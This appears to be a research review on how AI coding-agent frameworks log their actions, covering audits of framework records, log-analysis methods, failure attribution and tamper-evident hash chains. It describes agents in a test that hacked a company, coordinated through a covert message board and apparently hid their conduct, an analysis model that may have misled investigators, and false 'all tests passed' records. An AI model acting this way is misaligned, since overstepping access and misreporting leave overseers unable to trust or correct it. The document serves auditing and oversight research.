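| aider (22 May 2026) | Chat history in Markdown | Append-only, but an ordinary file that anyone can edit |
| SWE-agent (16 July 2026) | JSON file | Not append-only; leaves out replies that the harness refused |
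| mini-swe-agent (17 August 2026) | JSON file | Not append-only; can lack the last step if time runs out |
| cline (23 August 2026) | JSON files | Not append-only; can shorten long file reads |
| opencode (24 August 2026) | SQLite database | Not append-only |

Even a detailed record may not match what the model received. In some runs, cline cut a long tool output to 8,000 characters before sending it to the model but saved the full text. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the model had seen the text that was cut. In other runs, cline sent the model a long file but saved a shortened version, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model had not seen the missing text.

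The model's reasoning may also be missing. A framework can't save reasoning that the model's provider doesn't return. When Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, the model returned only tool calls, so none of the 28 records contains any text from the model. A reviewer could see what the agent did but had no explanation from the model.

### When agents pass results as text

Codex ends each turn with a message in ordinary text, and other harnesses also get free text from a model unless they request a schema. If a harness passes on only that text, the next program has to work out what it means. Suppose `reviewer-1` gives the last three payment files to a subagent:

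```python
text = run_subagent("Review refunds.py, retry.py and webhooks.py")
report.append(text)
```

The subagent might return any of these:

- "No defects in refunds.py, retry.py or webhooks.py."
- "I can't help with files that contain payment credentials."
- "Error: time limit reached."

All three are valid strings, so the program accepts whichever one it receives and adds it to the report. Searching for words such as "error" would not reliably separate them, because a successful review can also contain the word, as in "The error handling in retry.py is correct."

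Real logs can also make a framework's messages look like the model's. SWE-agent stored its own message about a timeout as if the model had written it. When a model formats an edit badly, aider prints an error that can look like a reply from the model in the saved chat. A program that used these logs to count the model's answers would include both messages.

The text also has no link to the run that produced it. If two subagents return findings and `reviewer-1` merges them, Dana's colleague can't tell from the merged text which subagent read `refunds.py`. Nian and colleagues describe a similar gap in a log that shows an agent's call to an outside service. The log doesn't show that another agent assigned the task or that the third-party add-on behind the call was selected during the run.

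A harness could return a few fields with the text:

```json
{"status": "refused", "run_id": "t-42", "parent_call_id": "call-8",
 "files_opened": [],
 "text": "I can't help with files that contain payment credentials."}
```

The harness can fill in the identifiers and the list of opened files, and it can detect when a run timed out. It may not detect a refusal written in ordinary prose, so the subagent might have to supply that status. But Dana would be able to tell from an empty `files_opened` list that something was wrong, even if the status was `complete`.

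Plain text works between any two agents without an agreed schema, and another language model can often recognise a refusal in it. But if the run identifier is missing, neither a person nor a machine can recover it from the text alone.

A trace solves only part of this problem. Wang and colleagues point out in their log-analysis survey that a trace's span types and parent links are structured, but the questions and messages inside it are still mostly free text. Dana's colleague could follow the links to the right subagent but would still have to read its answer to find out whether it had refused.

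### An audit of sixteen frameworks

Dai and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could check a framework's record without trusting the software that wrote it. They examined sixteen open-source frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and LangChain's deepagents, and found that none allowed this.

| Score | What the framework keeps | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Present | An append-only log, protected by hashes or signatures, that outsiders can compare with evidence from a source other than the framework | 0 |
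| Partial | A lasting append-only audit log, but one that requires trust in the framework | 3 |
| Absent | No such log, a record kept only for resuming work, or a history that the framework rewrites or deletes in normal use | 13 |

The three partial scores went to cline, moatless-tools and deepseek-harness. Of these, deepseek-harness computes a checksum over its log, but the same software writes both.

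The audit worked as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 5 read each framework's source code at a fixed version. It had the scoring rules but not the expected answer, and it had to quote a file and line for every verdict.
2. It did this three times for each framework, and the majority decided the score.
3. A program confirmed that the cited files existed.
4. Claude Opus reviewed every "absent" verdict and named files that the earlier readings might have missed. Three new readings then checked those files. This moved one framework from absent to partial and none to present.
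5. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated the audit and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen scores. It gave aider a partial score instead of absent.

People checked very little of the main result. Human judges reviewed only one of the scores on outside checking, the disputed one for aider, and sided with "absent". The other fifteen rest on language models' readings of the code, though other people can verify them from the quoted files and lines. Dai and colleagues also scored nine other properties, such as whether a framework validates its settings. Two people re-judged 33 of those scores and agreed with the model on 26, one short of the 80% minimum the researchers had set in advance, so the researchers draw no conclusions from these properties.

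The sixteen frameworks are not a representative sample. Thirteen came from an earlier survey of coding agents, and four had five or fewer code changes in the year before the audit. Dai and colleagues excluded Claude Code because its source code isn't public. LangGraph, CrewAI, Microsoft's agent framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK are not among the sixteen, so the result may not apply to them. The audit covers frameworks as released, but a company can add its own recorder outside the framework.

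The standard is also demanding. A framework could sign a complete log of every action and still fail, because the signature would come from the software being examined. Dai and colleagues stated this rule explicitly only after the models had finished scoring, although they say it changed no scores.

A less demanding test gave similar results. Dai and colleagues had the model score whether each framework's main session record was at least append-only. Fourteen of the sixteen failed, including Codex, OpenHands and deepagents. Only aider and deepseek-harness passed, and the three readings of aider differed. Cline and moatless-tools failed because they rewrite or delete their session records, even though each keeps a separate append-only audit log.

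### The calls missing from SWE-agent's records

A framework can lose information without anyone altering its files. SWE-agent, a research tool that fixes software bugs, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends three, this happens:

1. SWE-agent refuses the whole reply.
2. It tells the model that its last output included multiple tool calls and asks for a single call.
3. The model sends one call, which SWE-agent carries out.
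4. SWE-agent saves the accepted call but neither the refused reply nor its own refusal.

The saved record looks complete. Dai and colleagues found the gap only because their test environment kept its own copy of everything that passed between SWE-agent and the model.

Researchers ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent 28 times with GPT-5.5. The model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%), spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. Of the missing calls, 21 came in replies that contained several calls, and 14 included a `timeout` setting that SWE-agent doesn't accept. The researchers could not explain the other two.

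How often this happens depends on the model. The next table counts SWE-agent records that would mislead a reader because they omit a call or present the harness's text as the model's.

| Model | SWE-agent runs | Misleading records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 15 |

The figure for GPT-5.5 is 15 rather than 19 because the automatic comparison behind this count missed four of the affected records. Across all five coding agents, Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records were misleading. Of these, 31 came from SWE-agent and two from aider. The two aider records lacked summaries that aider had kept only in memory. Each run was limited to seven minutes, so the rates may differ for longer work.

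SWE-agent never carried out the refused calls, so the gap hides what the model tried to do, not changes to files. If a refused reply had included a command to delete a folder, nobody reading the record would know. The gap also makes a run harder to reproduce, because the model's next prompt contained the refusal, and a replay built from the saved record would give the model a different prompt.

### Security findings in six projects

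Nian and colleagues looked for a different kind of weakness in public agent code, using results from Agent Audit, a program that scans source code for security problems without running it. The program reported 617 findings in six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from a model without checking it, which could let a malicious instruction run commands or send data elsewhere.

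Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these findings do not measure logging, but argue that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce evidence an auditor can trust. This is true in some cases. For example, an instruction hidden in a web page could make an agent edit its own log if the agent has access. But a tool can also accept dangerous input and record it accurately. Agent Audit might flag a tool that passes a model's text straight to a command line, even if the harness logged every command in full.

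Nian and colleagues call the result a lower bound on the problem. Whether it is one depends on how many of the findings are real, because a scan of this kind can flag harmless code. In a separate test on known weaknesses, Agent Audit found three to four times as many as general-purpose scanners did, but that result measures how much the scanner misses and is weak evidence about false alarms. The 617 findings are a good reason to inspect the six projects, but they don't show what any of the projects records or how often its records are wrong.

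### Why frameworks keep less

Agents' logs can contain passwords and other secrets. Khan and K S searched 45 Copilot sessions from one developer at Intel, recorded between April and October 2026, for text that looked like a credential. They found matches in 1,326 records from 16 sessions. Some matches may be harmless, because the search included anything that looked like a password setting. But 208 matches had the format of a real access token. These were repeats of five distinct tokens and appeared in 11 sessions.

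The agents had copied much of this text themselves:

| Where the credential-like text appeared | Records |
|---|---|
| User's prompts | 44 |
| Agent's messages | 654 |
| Arguments of tool calls | 628 |

A filter that cleaned only the user's prompts would therefore have left almost all the matches in the log. One developer's sessions show how a few secrets can end up in hundreds of entries, but not how common the problem is elsewhere. Where the law requires a company to keep its logs for months, any secrets in them are kept too.

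Soei, the prototype that Khan and K S built, avoids this by leaving out prompts, messages, commands and tool outputs and replacing file paths with hashes. The researchers found no credentials in the resulting log, which is unsurprising because it contains almost no text in which one could appear. The drawback is that an auditor could see that the agent ran a command after its last edit but not what the command was.

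Saving space is a weaker reason to keep less, at least for text. The 45 sessions took up 76.1 MB, and Soei's log took up 15.2 MB. A company with thousands of developers would need far more space, but some of it would hold duplicates. SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent record the whole conversation again at every step, and a program can remove the copies without losing anything.

Limits on size or age also tend to remove the longest jobs. A monitoring tool that read back only 2 MiB of each transcript would miss 48.1% of the data in the 45 sessions, although only six transcripts exceeded that size. Age limits can be a problem because people return to old work. When one session read a file that another had changed, the median gap was 8.8 days. With a 30-day limit, some of the earlier sessions could be gone by the time somebody asks how the file was produced.

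Fast development probably plays a part as well, because a promise to keep the log format stable would restrict what developers could change. Codex's developers made 8,779 changes to its main code in the year to August 2026, or about 24 a day, and opencode's made 13,274. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because Dai and colleagues found no record that an outsider could check in either the busiest or the dormant projects, or in the earlier versions they examined.

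Developers can also save effort by logging each tool call when the agent requests it, without recording the result. Khan and K S found that 40 of 3,548 edit requests (1.1%) never succeeded, and a log of requests alone would show all 40 as changes to the code.

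## How reviewers read the records

Reviewers with questions about an agent's past work have to answer them from the records the framework kept. They can query the log's fields, search its text, ask a language model to read it, or read it themselves. Each method suits different questions and fails in different ways.

| Method | Suitable questions | Example from Dana's review | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
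| Fixed query | Counts, times and comparisons between fields | Did somebody approve the write before it happened? | A missing field produces an empty or misleading result |
| Text search | Anything with predictable wording | Did any command return "permission denied"? | It misses the same event in other words |
| Model reader | Behaviour that is easy to describe but has no fixed wording | Did the agent give up on a file because it was difficult? | It reports things that aren't there, or misses things in a long log |
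| Person | Judgements, and checks on the other methods | Was it reasonable to skip `webhooks.py`? | People get through few logs, and they disagree |

A model is a poor choice of reviewer when the text of a record doesn't contain the answer. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, had a 24-billion-parameter model judge 660 customer-service runs, of which 64 had succeeded. The model called 99% of the runs failures, and its confidence in each verdict ranked them no better than chance. Success depended on the final state of a database, and a successful run could end with the same polite message as a failed one. A stronger model might do better, but it would still be guessing, whereas a program can settle the question exactly by comparing the database with the expected state.

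### A procedure for reading many logs

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to work through a large collection of logs. Its example starts with a test in which agents scored lower than expected on cybersecurity puzzles.

1. **Define the purpose.** They wanted to know whether they could trust the test's results.
2. **Prepare a database.** They removed incomplete runs, put the metadata into one format and ended up with 1,247 transcripts from four models.
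3. **Explore the logs.** They read a sample and found agents that declined steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.
4. **Refine the question.** "Can we trust the test?" became a question about refusals, with a list of signs to look for.
5. **Develop a scanner.** This is their word for any automated method of detecting a pattern, from a keyword search to a model with a prompt.
6. **Validate the scanner.** They compared its answers with a person's.
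7. **Use the results.** They could count refusals for each model, or rerun the affected puzzles.

The reviewers' first scanner searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. They replaced it with a model that read each transcript and chose one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The model needed the whole transcript, since an agent can refuse at first and comply later. In early trials it sometimes carried on with the puzzle in the transcript instead of choosing a category, so they rewrote the prompt. The model also had to cite the messages behind its verdict, which lets a person check it quickly.

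On 400 samples, the scanner had an F1 of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the right category 99.0% of the time. These figures need some caution because the text names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but then credits the results to Sonnet 4, and because a single researcher labelled the samples. The check also revealed agents that abandoned a puzzle by claiming it was unsolvable. Dubois and colleagues added this behaviour to their definition of a refusal and then compared the scanner with the same samples again, though a fresh set would have been a fairer test.

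Dubois and colleagues advise reviewers to also sample the transcripts a scanner doesn't flag, because checking only the flagged ones won't show what the scanner missed. Their advice on incomplete runs suits a comparison of models better than an audit, since the run that crashed may be the one Dana's colleague needs to find out why a file is damaged.

### What a score leaves out

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a pass or fail result gives too little information about an agent. An agent may pass by finding the answer online or after doing something dangerous, and it may fail because a tool was missing.

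Their main case is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers. Its usual score, pass^5, estimates how often an agent would succeed at the same task five times out of five:

```
pass^5 = average over all tasks of  C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)
```

Here n is the number of attempts at a task, c is the number that succeeded, and C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in nine of ten attempts gets 126 / 252, or 0.5, for that task.

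Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where stronger models did worse. They gave two language models the instructions, the log, the agent's answer and the expected answer, but withheld the score, and asked whether the agent should have passed. Then they checked each question by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty: nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

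That increase proves little by itself. The figures imply an average of about 1.6% on the 25 excluded tasks, and removing tasks that nearly everyone fails will always raise an average. The finding depends on the manual check that the tasks were faulty. An earlier study by Cuadron and colleagues found many of the same faults, which makes the finding more credible.

The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

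Kirgis and colleagues dispute the objection that scanners built on language models are as unreliable as the scores they are meant to check. They argue that looking for one behaviour in a log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They also point out that the acceptable error depends on the question. For a rare event such as a deleted database, a scanner should flag too much, because a person can quickly dismiss the false alarms. When a reviewer is estimating how common a behaviour is, false alarms and misses both distort the estimate.

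### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. The standard test for it, Who&When, contains failed runs by teams of agents, and people have labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. When Zhang and colleagues published it in 2025, their highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

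Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, used Who&When to test whether structure helps a reader. They gave Claude Opus 5 the same 125 failed runs in different forms:

| What the reader received | Right step | Right agent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 58 runs (46.4%) | 84 runs (67.2%) |
| Log grouped by agent | 61 runs (48.8%) | 79 runs (63.2%) |
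| Influence graph | 65 runs (52.0%) | 88 runs (70.4%) |
| Adaptive graph, in a single prompt | 63 runs (50.4%) | 81 runs (64.8%) |
| Adaptive graph that the reader could navigate | 69 runs (55.2%) | 89 runs (71.2%) |

A program made the grouped log by joining consecutive steps by the same agent, keeping every word. A model made the influence graph by summarising what each group of steps received and produced. It then linked two groups if the later one had reused the earlier one's work in a way connected to the failure.

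In one run, the agents had to count the physics papers in an online archive that were available in a certain file format. One agent wrote a script that looked for the format's name in each paper's web address, where it doesn't appear. Another agent ran the script and got 0, and the team gave 0 as its answer. The graph links the answer to the script's output and the output to the script, so a reader can trace the wrong answer back to the script.

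For the adaptive graph, an agent also decided where each group began and ended, and a second model checked the result. For the last row of the table, the reader followed links backwards and opened the original steps to check them. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the reader, it relied on the graph alone in only 1.6% of runs.

With the log grouped, Opus 5 found the right step in three more runs and the right agent in five fewer. Bakish and colleagues elsewhere describe differences of up to four runs as sampling noise, and the same standard should apply here. The full system's gain of 8.8 percentage points, or 11 runs, is better evidence. But they didn't test a reader that could navigate the raw log with similar tools, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the graph. The graph's links are also a model's conclusions about the failure, so building the graph is already part of the diagnosis.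 It also requires extra model use.

Weaker models benefited far more. Grouping raised Sonnet 4's accuracy at identifying the step where the mistake occurred from 20.6% to 48.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 19.8% to 45.2%. Their accuracy at identifying the agent responsible hardly changed. They could often identify the agent from the raw log, but not the exact step.

All these results come from the part of Who&When in which an algorithm assembled the agent teams. On runs by human-designed teams, the full system with Opus 5 found the right step only 29.3% of the time, compared with 22.4% when Opus 5 read the raw log.

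Accuracy figures for failure attribution can also be high for the wrong reason. Naagarajan and Streif tested rules that always name the first, middle or last step of a run without reading it. In their data, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. They therefore propose subtracting the best such rule's accuracy from a method's own:

```
lift = accuracy of the method - accuracy of the best position rule
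```

A method's lift is its accuracy minus the accuracy of the last-step rule. If a method is right 80% of the time and the rule is right 78% of the time, the lift is only two percentage points. The methods that Naagarajan and Streif tested had no lift on runs where the agent gave up, but several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

The last-step rule does well because of how people label failures. Most failed runs in the customer-service data were omissions, in which the agent stopped before finishing. An omission has no decisive step, so by convention people label the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs to look for an action that made success impossible and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. On those 66, the last-step rule performed close to chance.

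The error in Dana's review was also an omission. Three files were never opened, so no step in her log is the error. A tool that had to name a faulty step would still give her colleague one, and it would be wrong. A query that compares the planned files with the opened ones would give him the names of the three that were skipped.

### Whether capable readers still need a schema

If Opus 5 reads a raw log almost as well as a grouped one, a team might decide to skip schemas, save everything as text and have a good model interpret it later. The comparison with weaker models partly supports this, since grouping helped stronger models less. A model can also create fields after the logs are recorded. In the cybersecurity study, the scanner produced a refusal field from the log text, although nobody had planned one.

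This approach works when the text contains the answer, somebody can check a sample of the results, and an occasional error is acceptable. It is especially useful for questions nobody foresaw.

But even the "raw" logs in Who&When had some structure. Every step had a number and the name of the agent that acted, and the grouping program depended on those names. The experiment compared ways of presenting recorded fields, not logs with fields against logs without them. If the harness never logged an approval, no reader can recover it.

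Models are also an expensive and inconsistent way to answer routine questions. If Dana's company wants to know every week which of 5,000 runs changed a repository without approval, a query costs almost nothing and returns the same answer each time. A model would have to read all 5,000 logs and could make different mistakes each week. It makes sense to record known facts in fields and keep the full text for everything else.

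### An investigation with 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test and coordinated through a message board they had improvised. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), also describes in detail what it takes to read poor records at scale.

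They had two main sources:

- About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. Each had an approximate start and end time but no times for single actions.
- About 1.2 million entries from the message board. The board sat in one section of a software package store's cache, and that section held some 20 million entries in all. Most of the 1.2 million were fragments of about 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were messages.

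Several missing pieces of information created work or left questions open:

| Missing information | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Time of each action | The investigators had to estimate the times |
| Run that wrote each message | They had to search the transcripts for the writer |
| A consistent label for file fragments | They needed many search patterns to recognise and reassemble the files |
| Type and addressee of each message | They sorted messages with search patterns, and later with a model |
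| Whether an attempt to post succeeded | One set of about 110,000 messages probably included failed attempts |
| Reason each run ended | They still don't know why many runs stopped together on 12 July |

To estimate the times, they looked for moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example after running the `date` command. They then spread the actions between two known times evenly:

```
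estimated time = t1 + (k / n) × (t2 - t1)
```

Here t1 and t2 are the known times, n is the number of transcript entries from one to the other, and k is the position of the action, counted from t1. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again 20 entries later at 10:10, the fifth entry after the first reading gets a time of 10:02:30.

They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each one from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat understates the error, because known times tend to come in clusters, where estimates are easiest. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions as a check but said it could not do so for every action within its time and computing limits. A time field in each transcript entry would have made the estimates unnecessary.

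A run identifier on each message would have prevented even more confusion. The agents chose their own names on the board, and for some time the investigators weren't sure that a name always referred to the same agent. They thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

The missing identifiers also made it hard to tell whether the investigators had every transcript. For the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tried to find the writer of each of 100 random messages. OpenAI later repeated the exercise with more messages and estimated that those transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then searched for the board's location and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. In the combined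 set, an analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely writer of six more. If every message had carried a run identifier, a program could have listed the missing transcripts on the first day.

Nobody had designed a format for the board, and the agents had no reason to write structured fields. But the package store or the harness could have recorded which run made each request, regardless of what the agents wrote.

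Even if every field in the records had been perfect, the investigators would still have had a lot to read, because they wanted to know why agents joined in, whether they recognised that they were breaking the rules, and whether they tried to hide it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis and ran twelve scans for particular behaviours across all the transcripts. The model use cost about $400,000, which OpenAI covered with free credits. Wijk and colleagues don't say how much of this was spent on reconstruction and how much on interpretation, so the saving from better records is unknown.

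The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, more than three people could check in six days. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. It was itself one of the models involved in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. (Some transcripts also contained false tool results, which no improvement in format would have fixed.)

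Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Recorded fields would have removed this trade-off between accuracy and speed for simple facts such as who wrote a message and when.

The investigators also had provenance problems. They lost track of which agent had produced one piece of reasoning, and could no longer recall some of the scans from their first visit. For one anecdote, the analysis agent's notes were unclear about whether it had confirmed the outcome, and the investigators could not check because they had already left OpenAI's offices. The analysis agent needed to save a pointer to the supporting transcript and entry when it recorded each finding.

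## How a record can be protected and checked

A pointer to a log entry helps reviewers only if they can trust the entry. Cryptography can show whether somebody changed an entry after the harness wrote it. To find out whether the entry was true when written, reviewers need evidence from a source other than the harness.

### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues rate a record's protection on a scale from 0 to 3. The last column of this table follows from how each kind of protection works and isn't part of their scale.

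| Level | Protection | What somebody could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing | Edit, delete or reorder entries unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | The storage software refuses to delete or reorder entries | Get around the software and change the stored entries, which would show no sign of it |
| 2: hash-chained | A digest ties each entry to the one before it | Edit an entry and recalculate every later digest |
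| 3: signed | A digital signature covers each entry or batch of entries | Sign a false entry, if they hold the key |

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. An outside auditor can therefore check a signed log without access to the system that wrote it.

How well append-only storage protects a record depends on who controls the software. Dai and colleagues built a database table that let logging programs add rows but not edit or delete them. A second rule rejected any edit, but the table's owner could still remove that rule.

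Protection of any kind is rare. Of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues compared, only two could reveal a changed record.

### How a hash chain works

In a hash chain, software calculates a digest for each entry from the entry itself and the digest before it:

```
h_i = SHA-256( h_(i-1) || e_i )
```

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its digest, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a 64-character digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same digest.

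Suppose Dana's harness chains three entries from the payments review, and somebody later edits the second so that the agent seems to have opened all twelve files. The digests below are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Digest stored during the run | Digest recalculated after the edit | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| e_1: opened five files | `5be2...` | `5be2...` | Yes |
| e_2: opened four files, edited to seven | `a917...` | `7d60...` | No |
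| e_3: saved `review.md` | `03fc...` | `e148...` | No |

The third entry's digest no longer matches because h_3 depends on h_2, even though nobody changed the third entry itself. Dana's colleague can see that the record changed at or before the second entry.

The check works only if both programs turn an entry into exactly the same bytes. These two lines of JSON hold the same data but have different digests:

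```json
{"opened": 4, "failed": 0}
{"failed":0,"opened":4}
```

If a database returned an entry's fields in a different order, the entry's digest would change and an unaltered log would look altered. The software therefore has to put each entry into one canonical form, with fixed rules for field order, spacing and numbers, before it calculates the digest. Sharif's draft requires the canonical JSON rules in RFC 8785. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses CBOR, a binary format, because JSON leaves more room for programs to write decimals and accented characters differently.

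A chain protects only the data included in its digests. In Dai and colleagues' table, the digest covers an entry's text, type and sequence number but not its timestamp, so someone with permission to edit rows could change a timestamp without breaking the chain.

Chains also make deletion harder, which matters when the law gives someone a right to have personal data erased. Sharif handles this with a "tombstone", a record that replaces the deleted content and keeps the chain intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues put only a digest of the sensitive content in the chain and store the content separately, encrypted with a different key for each event. An operator can then give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without letting the auditor read the rest.

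The main weakness of a plain chain is that anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate the chain. If the person who edited Dana's log replaced `a917...` with `7d60...` and `03fc...` with `e148...`, every link would match again. Her colleague could detect the edit only if he had a copy of `03fc...` stored somewhere that person couldn't reach.

### Keeping digests outside the organisation

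Sending a digest to an outside party for safekeeping is called anchoring. The Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, anchors its log to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold and no single company can rewrite. It works like this:

1. The recorder chains each event as the agent works.
2. After a set number of events, 100 in most of the tests, it hashes the events' digests in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one digest is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last digest (M) is its root.
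3. It combines that root with the previous batch's result: R_t = SHA-256(M_t || R_(t-1)).
4. It publishes R_t, which is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the events.

To prove that one event belongs to a batch of 100, the operator discloses the event and about seven other digests. An auditor recalculates the path up to R_t and compares the result with the published value. The auditor would also detect a missing batch, because the next batch's value depends on it.

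The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events in four ways, at ten positions each. The table shows how often the recorder's checks detected the change.

| Change to the log | Chain only | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap the order of events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show two parties different histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

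The chain alone missed changes to the last event because this design stores each event's digest in the next event. Anchoring accounts for the difference in the last row. An operator can write two versions of a log, each with a valid chain, and show one to a customer and the other to a regulator, but only one version can match the value the operator published at the time.

A timestamping authority can anchor a digest without a blockchain by signing it together with the time it arrived. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is worth its extra overhead only when the two sides of a dispute haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. For an internal audit, they say, a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. They compared these options in theory and didn't test the alternatives.

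If an attacker takes over the computer, anchoring doesn't protect the events recorded since the last published digest. At one event per second and 100 events per batch, digests are published 100 seconds apart. Anchoring also doesn't help if the operator loses the log, because the events can't be recovered from a digest.

### What the protection costs

These measurements cover different kinds of work, so the table isn't a ranking.

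| Software and its work | Median time | Storage | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis: checks a tool call against policy, decides and records it | 8.3 ms per call | Not reported | 1,000 calls in a row |
| Agent Flight Recorder: plain JSON log for comparison | 20.3 µs per event | 272 bytes per event | 10,000 synthetic events, 30 runs, one Apple computer |
| Agent Flight Recorder: chain, batches and signed anchors | 47.6 µs per event | 512 bytes per event | The same |
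| Dai's logging proxy: copies traffic between harness and model | 1.2 ms per call | See below | 300 calls |

The Aegis figure from Nian and colleagues includes the time to send the call to a separate service and examine it there. One call in a hundred took longer than 23.1 ms, but even 23.1 ms is short compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model usually takes to respond.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event to the 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes that a plain log already takes. They describe the totals, about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, as what the system adds. The median doesn't reflect the slowest step, which is preparing the signed anchor when every hundredth event closes a batch. This step pushes the 99th percentile to about 30 ms, although a real system could do it in the background. In a replay of 38 events from real SWE-agent runs,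 the full system added about 14 microseconds per event.

Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates combine computation measured on a test network with assumed prices, so the actual costs will change with the market.

Time and money are therefore weak reasons to leave a log unprotected. A stronger objection is that the protection might not address the reviewer's problem.

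### A false record with a valid seal

A chain can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness recorded everything. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that if an action bypasses their recorder, the log contains no trace of it. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the harness writes the hash-chained records and is assumed to be honest. They declare a compromised harness, or an operator who can rewrite the store, out of scope.

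Dai and colleagues tested the limit by giving the coding agent aider a hash chain over its own record and then changing one function so that aider wrote a false record while it ran. In 14 runs, aider left the model's first reply out of the record. In another 14, it added a statement, which the model had never written, that the agent had rerun all the tests and that every one had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, correctly, because nobody changed the files afterwards.

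False entries aren't confined to experiments. The METR and Redwood investigators found false tool results in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined.

### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot a false record without cryptography. The readers were three language models and a panel of people. The records came from five coding agents working on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real software, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of bugs. The agents used Claude Sonnet 5 in the 140 primary runs.

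Each model received one record at a time and two items from outside the harness: the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code. It had to identify the fault that the agent was fixing and quote the passages that supported its answer. A program then looked up each quotation and determined who had written it. A citation counted as corroborated if it led to anything other than the agent's own words, even to tool output that the harness had saved. The models also labelled their own citations.

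| Reader | Named the fault | Citations corroborated, by the reader's own count | Citations corroborated, by the program's count | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 18 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 46 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 96% | 41% | 55 points |

The records helped the models identify the fault. With only the final code, no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs. Claude named it in 64% of runs with just the test output and code changes, and adding the record raised that by 27 points, to 91%. These success rates depend on the grader, though. They are based on the majority verdict of three grading models, and under the strictest grader alone, Claude's rate was 72% and Gemini's was 49%.

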